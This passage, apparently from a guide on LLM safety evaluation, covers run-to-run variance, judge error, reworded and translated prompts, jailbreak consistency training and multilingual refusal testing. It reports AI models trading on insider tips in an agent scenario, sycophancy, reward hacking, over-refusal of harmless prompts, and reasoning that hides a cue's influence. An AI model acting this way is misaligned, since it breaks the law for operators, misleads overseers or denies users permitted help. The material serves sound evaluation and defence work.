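With 500 prompts and one run each, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for both model A and model B. Ten runs per prompt reduce it to 0.3 points for model A but leave it at 1 point for model B, because repeating a prompt that always gives the same result adds no information. Five thousand different prompts with one run each would reduce it to 0.3 points for both.

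A developer doesn't know which model theirs resembles, but can estimate the within-prompt and between-prompt parts of the variance by running each prompt two or more times. If a share $\hat p$ of a prompt's $K$ runs failed, its within-prompt variance is about $\frac{K}{K-1}\hat p(1-\hat p)$. With 2 failures in 10 runs, this is 0.178. The average of these values over all prompts estimates the within-prompt part. The between-prompt part is estimated by the variance of the $\hat p$ values minus $1/K$ of that average. Without the subtraction, chance variation between runs would be counted as a difference between prompts.

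A practical plan is to run every prompt three to five times, then make many more runs of the prompts that flipped and of a random sample of those that didn't. The random sample is needed because a prompt that fails 1% of the time will usually show no failures in the first round. Broadwater's estimates settled after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, so that is a sensible size for the second round when failure rates are several per cent. Much rarer failures need the larger numbers of runs given above.

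### When the judge is inconsistent

More runs also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 20 times in slightly different words, and the judge mistakes 2% of refusals for compliance. The chance that the judge mislabels at least one of the 20 refusals is $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. A model that always refuses would then seem inconsistent on about a third of its prompts, although its average failure rate would be only 2 points too high.

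A judge's false alarms matter more in large samples. With 10,000 runs per prompt, a judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would find a false failure on about 63% of prompts. Angell and colleagues' automatic judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's responses, because it flagged only 17.9% of the requests. Some of those failures could still be errors. Cruder judges do much worse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) ran 50 requests 100 times each. A search for refusal phrases counted the attacker as successful on every request, while a manual check found success on about 42% of them.

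Larsen tested for this problem with two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which agreed on 89.0% of 35,040 responses. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the most common disagreement, Llama called a response a refusal and Claude called it partial compliance. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He concludes that at least two thirds of the flips were real. This is plausible but not certain, because both judges could make the same mistake and he had no human labels to check them against.

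A judge that labels identical text consistently can still cause false flips, because it may label two equivalent refusals differently when their wording varies. Among prompts where Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same response each time, the label changed in only 0.2% of cases. If the model repeats one misjudged response word for word, the error appears instead as a failure on every run, and the model looks like model B.

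Adding judges can reduce error in a safety score more than asking one judge again. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges label 141 responses from recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety score, and disagreement between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three versions of their instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, but would require nine judgements per response instead of one. Using five versions and repeating each judgement eight times would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 judgements per response.

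Several judges may still share a bias. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that judge models tend to give higher marks to models from their own family, so the judges on a panel should come from different developers. People should also check some of the panel's judgements. A reviewer can remove false flips by reading the responses on both sides of each apparent one, as Kadadekar did. Reading a sample of responses to prompts with no apparent flip is just as necessary, because a judge that misses harmful responses makes an erratic model look consistent.

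## Testing the same request in different words

A safety benchmark usually puts each harmful request to a model in one wording, but users will ask for the same thing in other words. To find out how much a single wording misses, a tester can write several versions of each request and count the requests that get an unsafe response to any version. This count can be misleading because rewording may change what a request asks for, and some responses might have changed on a rerun anyway. In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a test that controls for both problems.

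### Five versions of 370 requests

The requests came from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench, and covered physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent crime. The researchers kept the original English wording and added four versions of each request. The first was a paraphrase, which they made by machine-translating the request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back into English. The second was a Chinese translation, and the third was an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese. The fourth recast the request as an indirect or hypothetical question.

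The researchers prepared all the versions in advance and sent the same text to every model. Earlier studies often told the tested model to translate or rephrase the request, so a harmless response might only mean that the model was bad at translating. Machine translation also never refuses, whereas a safety-trained model may soften a harmful request or refuse to reword it. Only the indirect questions needed a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which was also one of the five models under test.

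The models ran at temperature zero, with responses limited to 256 tokens. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by Anthropic, which had developed none of the five models tested. A person labelled 185 of the responses without seeing the judge's labels. On unsafe compliance, the person and the judge agreed with a kappa of 0.86 overall, 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in the mixed language. A judge that was much worse at Chinese could have made the versions appear to differ when they did not.

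A judge's score can also depend on how a refusal is worded. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports Llama Guard 3's scores for differently worded refusals with the same meaning. The average score for each wording was above 0.95, but on some prompts a paraphrase changed the score by as much as 0.99.

### Counting failures across wordings

Here are some invented results for ten harmful requests in the five versions:

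| Request | Standard | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed language | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 2 | Refused | Refused | Unsafe | Refused | Refused |
| 3 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Unsafe | Refused |
| 4 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Unsafe |
| 5 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Vague answer |
| 6 to 10 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

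One request fails in the standard wording. The worst single form is the version with the most failures, and here three versions tie with two each. The union is the number of requests that fail in at least one version, which is four. New exposure is the number of requests that are safe in the standard wording but fail in another version, which is three.

The mixed fraction is the share of requests that the model refuses in some versions but not in others. It is four in ten, counting request 5, where the vague answer does no harm, but not request 1, which the model never refuses.

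Results from the worst single version understate the problem when different requests fail in different versions. A tester who used only the Chinese version would find the failures on requests 1 and 2 but miss those on 3 and 4. On average, a tester who picks one version at random finds 1.6 of the four failures (40%), and one who picks three finds 2.8 (70%).

The union can only grow as a tester adds versions. It can also grow with reruns of the same wording, so a model that failed at random would seem sensitive to wording. To measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues ran the standard wording five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The rate of new exposures in these reruns, called the noise floor, was zero for both models, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in wording. With 370 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

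### Results for five models

The first four columns of figures cover the harmful requests. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts that a model answered in their standard wording but refused in another.

| Model | Standard wording | Worst single form | Union | New exposure | New over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
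| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

No version was the most dangerous for all five models. The researchers made 20 comparisons between a reworded version and the standard one, and only six showed a clear difference in unsafe compliance. The only clear increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where responses to 24 requests changed from safe to unsafe and 2 changed from unsafe to safe. The other five clear differences were reductions. However, the test could have missed moderate effects, because few requests changed label in any one comparison.

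Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest new exposure of the five models, even though its average unsafe compliance fell from 14.9% in the standard wording to 7.8% in Chinese and 6.5% in the mixed language. Many requests became safe in other wordings while different ones became unsafe, so the averages alone can mislead.

On average, one version chosen at random revealed about 53% of a model's failures, two revealed 73% and three revealed 85%. The standard wording did slightly better than a random version, revealing 58% on average, with a range of 44% to 75%. These percentages count only the failures revealed by at least one of the five versions, so a sixth might reveal more. Three versions are a reasonable minimum, but the 85% may not hold for other kinds of rewording.

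Some requests tended to get unsafe responses in several versions. If each version had failed independently at the observed rates, the unions would have been between 26% and 58%, but they were between 12% and 28%. The mixed fraction was 15% to 18% for the two GPT models, 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Changes in meaning explain little of the new exposure. When the researchers kept only the versions that the judge rated as preserving the original intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the unions for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did not change.

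The harmless prompts were 250 questions from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. New over-refusals ranged from 6% to 18%, so rewording can cause both kinds of error. A developer who responds to new exposure by making the model stricter may increase over-refusal. These figures don't show that one error is more sensitive to wording than the other, because the harmful and harmless prompts were on different topics. The noise floor also came only from harmful requests.

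Three of the four rewordings used the same machine-translation tool, so they are less varied than they seem. The fourth, indirect questions, did not use it and still produced new exposures of 1.1 to 4.6% on its own in the three models for which the paper gives figures. The test covered only single-turn conversations in English and Chinese. The 256-token limit may have cut off some responses before they became harmful.

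### Why Larsen found flips at temperature zero

Larsen also reran prompts at temperature zero, and the safety decision flipped on 4.9 to 12.0% of them. The source of the prompts does not explain the difference. According to the October 2026 revision of his paper, they came from AdvBench and HarmBench, not BeaverTails, so both studies used the same benchmarks. But the studies differed in several other ways.

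Larsen tested small models, whose decisions may be less firm than those of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Variation in the text can't fully explain the flips, because DeepSeek-V3's label never changed even though its wording nearly always did, while Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses on 73.4% of prompts and its label still flipped on 5.1%.

The studies also used different labels. Larsen counted any change between his three labels as a flip, while Zhou and colleagues counted a new exposure only when a safe response became unsafe. A refusal that turned into a vague, harmless answer could therefore count as a flip in Larsen's study but not as a new exposure in the other.

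The judges also ran at different settings. Zhou and colleagues ran theirs at temperature zero. In Larsen's comparison of the four models, the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku at a temperature of 1.0, so it could label the same text differently each time. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses on 154 prompts, and the judge labelled those responses inconsistently on 9 of them. At least 9 of that model's 81 flips therefore came from the judge.

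Topics probably mattered too. Larsen's least stable prompts were requests for copyrighted material, a category that Zhou and colleagues did not include.

Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. A tester can't assume that a noise floor of zero will hold for another model or judge, or at the higher temperatures that many services use. Suppose four rewordings produce new exposures on 9% of requests, and four reruns of the standard wording produce them on 5%. Only the 4-point difference is evidence that wording matters. The number of reruns should match the number of rewordings.

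### A trading scenario with the names changed

Surface changes can have much larger effects when a model acts as an agent. In 2024, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published a scenario in which a language model trades shares for a struggling company. The model receives a tip about a coming merger and a warning that management would disapprove of using inside information. Trading on the tip would be illegal.

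Testers later wrote 36 variations of this scenario. Some changed the names, punctuation, formatting or wording, and others were full rewrites. The testers ran each version 300 times on seven models at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never traded on the tip, but Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B often did. Three models had no violations on one version and violation rates of 70% to 88% on another.

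Changing only the company's name had a large effect on Llama 3.3. It broke the law in 43.0% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88.3% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs per version, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 points. Repeated sets of 300 runs with the original text also varied much less than the altered versions did.

Changes in wording had the largest effect overall, but the full rewrites also altered small details. In one rewrite, a loss of 7% became 8% and the merger became an acquisition. These changes shouldn't affect whether insider trading is acceptable, but they mean the rewrites isolate the effect of wording less cleanly than the change of name does. All the results come from a single dilemma, so they show how large the effect can be but not how common it is.

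### When the test prompt is public

The altered versions had lower violation rates on average than the published scenario. To investigate, the testers wrote another 200 versions, 50 in each of four length bands, and ran each one 100 times. They found four patterns:

| Example | Violations |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None in any version |
| Llama 2 | More common as prompts approached the published length, and still common in much longer ones |
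| Claude 3 Haiku | Most common near the published prompt and its length, and rarer in much shorter or longer versions |
| Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 | Concentrated on the published prompt or versions of similar length |

Llama 3.3 committed insider trading in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt, but in 1% with the shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in no runs with the much shorter versions and in about 30% with the slightly shorter ones. Both models could evidently recognise insider trading and refuse, at least with some wordings.

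One possible explanation is that the scenario, or descriptions of how earlier models behaved in it, got into the training data. The dataset included a marker string so that developers would leave it out of training, but they may not have done so. Or the original wording may encourage trading in some subtle way that the rewrites removed. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and length may have an effect of its own.

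A model's result on a public test prompt can therefore be misleading. Here, two models did worse on the public prompt than on other wordings. A developer could also train a model to refuse that exact prompt, which would make the model look safer than it is. A tester can guard against both errors by keeping some wordings unpublished and reporting the results for them separately.

Choosing the wordings is hard because there is no agreed list of the ways a prompt can vary. A small project in mid-2026 proposed a taxonomy that runs from formatting and typing errors to changes of tone, sentiment and framing. The researchers used 26 variations to test 14 models for honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). They expected deeper changes to have larger effects and more capable models to be more consistent, but found no clear trend in either case.

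The main exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models. The study used only two or three base prompts per test and four runs of each variation, too few to rule out other patterns. Its taxonomy is still a useful checklist, though testers should check carefully that the deeper changes preserve the request's intent. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, for example, indirect questions slightly raised unsafe compliance in two models and lowered it in three.

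### Training on pairs of prompts

Consistency training directly rewards a model for treating two wordings of a request alike, which ordinary preference tuning doesn't do. In the best-known safety version, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied it to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025). A jailbreak might put a harmful request inside a role-play or hide it in a long list of harmless ones.

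Each training example needs a clean prompt, which makes the request directly, and a wrapped prompt, which adds the jailbreak. The model first responds to the clean prompt. Training then makes that response more probable after the wrapped prompt, using the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta\big(y\mid x_{\text{wrapped}}\big),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. This method is known as bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, because James Chua and colleagues had designed it to reduce biases such as sycophancy. Nobody has to write the target responses. If the developer changes the safety policy and the model already follows it on clean prompts, new training data can come from the model itself.

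The researchers kept only examples in which the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 per model. Without this filter, an unsafe response to a clean prompt would become a training target, and the model could learn to be consistently unsafe.

They also tried activation consistency training (ACT), which makes the model's internal activity on the wrapped prompt resemble its activity on the clean one. It compares only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. A third method used DPO, with the response to the clean prompt as the preferred one and the response to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

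| Training | Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | Successful jailbreaks, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which are written to resemble jailbreaks. BCT caused fewer such refusals in Gemma 3 27B, where successful ClearHarm jailbreaks fell from 76.4% to 11.0% and the share of WildJailbreak prompts answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4%. The harmless sets had only 86 and 105 prompts, so small differences in the last two columns mean little.

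The over-refusal is unsurprising because every training target was a refusal. Irpan and colleagues did not try to prevent it, and they expect that adding harmless examples would help. A developer could also reverse the method by finding harmless requests that the model answers in one wording but refuses in another, then training it to answer both helpfully. This would address the new over-refusals that Zhou and colleagues found.

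The jailbreak results don't show how well BCT works on ordinary rewordings. A developer could test this by training with paraphrases and translations as the wrapped prompts, then comparing new exposure before and after training, using kinds of rewording left out of the training set.

### Later methods

BCT trains on a fixed set of responses, which the model may partly memorise. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead had the model respond to the wrapped prompt afresh at each training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the clean prompt, scores every token of the response. For token $y_t$, the difference to be reduced is

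$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{\text{wrapped}})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose the model has begun to comply and gives the next token a probability of 0.6, while the frozen copy gives it 0.1. The difference in log probability is $\log 6$, or about 1.8, so training makes that token less likely. Training corrects the model's own mistakes, including those it makes partway through a response.

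Jailbreaks from a fixed set succeeded 32 to 38% of the time against models without this training. They succeeded at most 1% of the time against models with it, and at most 4% against models trained with BCT. The researchers then ran a harder test by training an attacker model against each defended model. The new method stopped about 99% of these attacks. Its advantage over BCT is uncertain, because the paper's abstract reports that BCT stopped 87%, but its results section implies about 95%.

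The difference in side effects was clearer. After BCT for jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, whereas the new method preserved much more of the model's ability. But the new method requires new responses at every training step and a second model to score them. Han and colleagues also didn't compare it with ordinary DPO or reinforcement learning.

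Another successor matches how often a behaviour occurs and leaves the rest of the response free. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested it on multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading cue. Let $p_x$ be the share of responses that follow the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share that give the same answer when the cue is absent. With $T=1$ for a response that follows the cue and 0 for one that doesn't, the reward is

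$$r=-(p_x-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p_x)$$

If the shares are 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue gets $-0.35\times0.6=-0.21$, and one that doesn't gets $+0.14$. Both rewards shrink to zero as the two shares converge.

In these experiments, BCT made the model less likely to mention a cue in its reasoning when the cue still changed its answer, which would make the influence harder to detect. Rate matching mostly avoided this problem. It needed only 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts per question.

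Rate matching might suit rewordings, because it can handle more than two prompts and doesn't need a clean one. For a harmful request, the target could be the lowest rate of unsafe compliance among several wordings. An average would be a poor target, since it would reward the model for becoming less safe on its safest wordings. Imran and colleagues tested only sycophancy, so the method's value for refusals is unknown.

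### Consistently wrong

Consistency training can spread a fault as well as remove one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, applied seven methods to models deliberately trained to misbehave. BCT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by 48.5 percentage points, and ACT reduced it by 55.2. But ACT raised sycophancy by 18.8 points, and BCT raised it by 10.0 on average, though BCT's result varied more between runs. These models were already sycophantic on many of the clean prompts, so training extended the fault to the wrapped ones.

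A well-behaved model should be less vulnerable, and in Llama models that had already been instruction-tuned, the average rise in sycophancy across methods was close to zero. However, scores for harmful compliance on a separate safety test rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. Any further training can weaken refusals, so consistency may not be the cause, but developers should repeat their safety tests afterwards.

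Training a model to ignore a cue can also make it ignore useful information. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods, including BCT, ACT and rate matching, on two small models. The training cues were suggested answers, most of them wrong. All four methods reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones, so the models had learned to give suggestions less weight without learning to distinguish right from wrong.

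The effect also depended on where the cue appeared. Every training cue came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the errors the cue caused, and BCT made one of the models slightly worse than it had been before training.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals. Still, they suggest two tests for a model trained to ignore jailbreak text. One is to move the jailbreak text to a part of the prompt where it never appeared in training. The other is to add a genuine reason for the request and check whether that reason still affects the response.

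## Testing across harm topics and languages

A model's overall safety score can hide a weak harm category, just as a cost model's overall accuracy can. Suppose a test has ten categories with 100 prompts each, and a model responds safely to every prompt in nine categories but to only 80 of the 100 fraud prompts. Its overall score is 98%. The score also depends on the mix of prompts. If fraud prompts made up 30% of the test, the same model would score 94%.

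Separate scores for each category would reveal the problem, but each one rests on fewer prompts. As with repeated runs, a clean record doesn't rule out failures. After $n$ independent prompts without one, the highest true failure rate still compatible with the result, at the 95% level, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With no failures in 100 prompts, each of the nine perfect categories could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes 1,000 prompts. The fraud score is also uncertain, because 20 failures in 100 prompts are compatible with a true failure rate of 13% to 29%. Two failures in ten prompts would give the same 80% score, but the range would be 3% to 56%.

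Splitting the results by language as well produces so many cells that some will look worse than others by chance. Ten categories in 60 languages make 600 cells. If every cell had 100 prompts and a true failure rate of 1%, about 220 cells would have no failures and about 11 would have four or more. A tester who finds a cell with many failures should therefore try new prompts from the same category and language before looking for a cause.

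### Turning 200 requests into 216,486 prompts

Few safety datasets cover less widely spoken languages, and a language model may refuse to translate a harmful request. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, used templates to avoid such refusals. One English request, for example, is for a message urging students to join in bullying a classmate. A language model replaces the students, the bullying and the classmate with labelled slots so that it can translate the sentence without refusing. It then fills the slots in the new language, and another model checks the result.

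Each request has a main template and two paraphrases in every language. The model fills the slots in each version in up to five ways, giving up to 15 harmful prompts per request in each language. It also fills the slots with harmless words to test for over-refusal.

A third kind of prompt uses local references. One of the ordinary German versions of the bullying request asks for text urging football fans to harass a referee, while the local version asks for text urging a real far-right movement to harass naturalised citizens. Olmo-3-7B refused all five ordinary versions but complied with the local one. The local version arguably asks for something worse, so it differs from the ordinary versions in more than wording.

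The researchers made two sets of prompts. The first, used only for evaluation, expands 200 HarmBench requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. The second expands 2,500 WildGuardMix requests, nearly all adversarial, into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. The researchers used 2,000 of these WildGuardMix requests for training and 500 for testing. They kept all versions of a request on the same side of the split, so no model trained on a translation of a test prompt.

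People with experience in AI safety or content moderation checked 440 of the prompts in 11 languages. They agreed with the "harmful" label in 91% of their judgements but with the "benign" label in only 65%. When they rejected a "benign" label, it was often because the prompt still seemed harmful to them. Some of the over-refusals in this study may therefore be justified.

The results are less precise than the large number of prompts suggests. Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe responses to 13.7% of about 174,000 translated HarmBench prompts, but those prompts all come from 200 requests, and a model that fails on one version of a request is likely to fail on others. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore resampled whole requests, with all their versions, and got a range of 12.2% to 15.2%. This is about nine times as wide as the range would be if the prompts were independent, when the margin of error would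 be about 0.16 percentage points.

Resampling doesn't give a useful interval when there are no failures, because it can't produce a failure that isn't in the data. Olmo answered none of the 200 original English requests unsafely, so the study gives a 95% interval of 0.0% to 0.0%. The formula above gives an upper limit of about 1.5%.

### Seven models in 60 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues tested seven leading open models, including two versions of Apertus, a Swiss model that their own group helps to develop. The first three columns of figures show how often each model gave unsafe responses to harmful HarmBench prompts. The last column shows how often it refused harmless prompts.

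| Model | English templates | All languages, ordinary versions | Local references | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
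| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

Olmo had the highest rate of unsafe compliance across all languages, but a test in English alone would have ranked it among the safest models. Llama and Gemma were less safe in English than in translation. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that translation into Chinese made some models less safe and others safer. The effect of translation can also depend on the prompts. Gemma was safer in translation on HarmBench, but on the WildGuard test its rate of unsafe compliance was 1.6% in English and 3.2% in translation.

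The averages over languages hide large differences as well. Olmo's rate was 2.4% in French and 25.8% in Albanian. Llama's results on the WildGuard test show why the two kinds of error belong side by side:

| Language | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 0.6% | 46.8% |
| Dutch | 1.2% | 50.2% |
| English | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| Chinese | 12.2% | 1.6% |
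| Japanese | 14.1% | 2.2% |

Llama scores far better on harmful prompts in Dutch than in Japanese, but mostly because it refuses more readily in Dutch, not because it recognises harm better. It also refuses half of the harmless Dutch prompts. The languages with weak results in this table are among the most widely spoken, so a shortage of text in those languages is unlikely to fully explain the results.

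Unusable responses can also distort the score in a cell. On the WildGuard test, Neuwinger and colleagues excluded responses that were empty or endlessly repetitive, which removed about 15% of Apertus 70B's responses. In Amharic, the model got stuck in loops on most prompts, so its 9.0% rate of unsafe compliance describes only the minority of prompts to which it gave a usable response.

### Weak topics differ between models

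The study also breaks the HarmBench results down by topic. These are the rates of unsafe compliance for four of the models, with the number of original requests in each category:

| Category | Requests | Gemma 4 31B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 34 | 11.6% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 11.6% |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 6.1% | 19.2% | 8.8% | 24.9% |
| Chemical and biological | 28 | 1.3% | 14.1% | 7.3% | 18.2% |
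| Other illegal activity | 58 | 2.3% | 11.0% | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| Other harm | 21 | 1.3% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| Harassment and bullying | 19 | 0.7% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 2.3% |

The two Apertus models have similar overall rates, but the smaller one is weakest on misinformation and the larger one on cybercrime, so they need different fixes.

The number of distinct requests matters as much here as it does for the overall rates. Under a different set of categories, Gemma's worst result is 27.8%, on privacy and property. The hundreds of prompts behind that figure are all versions of one request, so it doesn't show that Gemma has a general weakness on the subject.

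The ranking of topics also depends on the test. Crime had the highest rates in the WildGuard test for all seven models, while sexual and other explicit content had the lowest. Explicit content made up 135 of the 500 original requests, which lowered the overall rates. In HarmBench, under the same categories, misuse such as malicious code and misinformation had higher rates than crime. Neuwinger and colleagues left out HarmBench's copyright requests, so their results can't be compared with the contrast Larsen found between copyright and self-harm.

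### When paraphrases help and when they don't

On HarmBench, six of the seven models gave unsafe responses less often with the paraphrased templates than with the main template. Apertus 70B had the largest drop, from 15.0% to 11.8%. The seventh model, GPT-OSS, stayed at 0.4%.

On the WildGuard test, paraphrases made all seven models less safe, and the rate for Apertus 70B rose from 11.7% to 15.4%. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that this is because a WildGuard request often has a long, elaborate cover story, and a paraphrase can change how that story presents the request. They contrast this with a HarmBench request, which is usually one direct sentence that a paraphrase mostly restates.

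On HarmBench, Olmo's average rate fell slightly with paraphrasing, from 13.9% to 13.3%. But when the researchers compared the paraphrases with the main template for each request in each language, the paraphrases had the higher rate in 3,351 cases and the main template in 2,795. The average still fell because a minority of cases had very high rates under the main template.

The words used to fill the templates' slots affected whether Apertus 70B responded safely. It gave an unsafe response to 12.3% of the HarmBench templates when each was tried with one filling, and to 29.9% at least once when each was tried with all its fillings. Some of this increase comes from making more attempts, and some fillings also change what the user is asking for.

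Testing each request hundreds of times also magnifies the effect of the judge's false alarms. Each HarmBench request had about 870 versions, and Qwen gave at least one response labelled unsafe to 42.5% of the requests. A judge that wrongly flagged fewer than one safe response in 1,000 could produce that figure even if every response were safe.

Local references did not consistently make models fail more often. When the researchers changed only the references in each request, the failure rate rose from 11.2% to 13.1% for Apertus 8B and fell from 14.0% to 13.3% for Olmo. However, the requests that failed were often different, with an overlap of less than half. Two sets of ordinary references might also produce quite different failures, so this is only modest evidence that local references expose failures that translation misses.

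### Training on the templates

Neuwinger and colleagues then trained small models on the data: two versions of Apertus 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started with supervised fine-tuning on refusals of harmful prompts, helpful answers to harmless ones and general instructions. General instructions carried nearly three quarters of the weight. Next, they ran DPO on pairs of responses from the model itself. The table shows the HarmBench results, averaged over languages, for models that had already been instruction-tuned.

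| Model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after both stages | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after fine-tuning | Over-refusal, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

The safety gains were large and extended to 16 languages that were not in the training data. In those languages, Llama's unsafe rate fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, almost the same as in the training languages. However, the test prompts came from the same template process as the training prompts, so the improvement may be smaller on requests that people write themselves.

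DPO probably reduced over-refusal because of the pairs it used. For Apertus 8B, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs ranked a helpful answer to a harmless prompt above a refusal. Mu and colleagues' data lacked these low-ranked refusals. Olmo still refused harmless prompts about seven times as often as it had before training.

Olmo's average over-refusal rate across all languages rose from 2.7% to 19.8% after training. An English-only test would not have shown this increase, because the English rate went from 10.3% to 10.1%.

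Measured over-refusal also depends on the choice of harmless prompts. Llama's over-refusal rose by less than one percentage point on the template prompts, but from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, a separate English benchmark. The researchers judged about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts to be harmful, so some of those refusals may be correct. Apertus 8B's over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 82.6% to 34.6%.

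General ability also declined. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 7 to 16 points, and three of the four models lost between 5 and 8 points on MMLU. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data and the strength of the fine-tuning partly caused the declines.

Two judges from another model family checked 5,000 responses from Apertus 8B and Llama. They agreed only moderately with the original judge about unsafe compliance (kappas of 0.40 and 0.46), but they also found a clear fall in unsafe responses after training. One of them also labelled refusals, where its agreement with the original judge was much higher, at 0.90. Many of the extra refusals after fine-tuning were partial or hedged answers.

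These comparisons show that the whole training recipe works, but not how much the templates contributed. On MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts, Llama's average unsafe rate outside English fell from 3.3% to 0.9%. A Llama model that another team trained on its own refusal data in the RefusEU project scored 0.0%. MultiJail doesn't measure over-refusal, so that model may score lower only because it refuses more.

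### What developers publish

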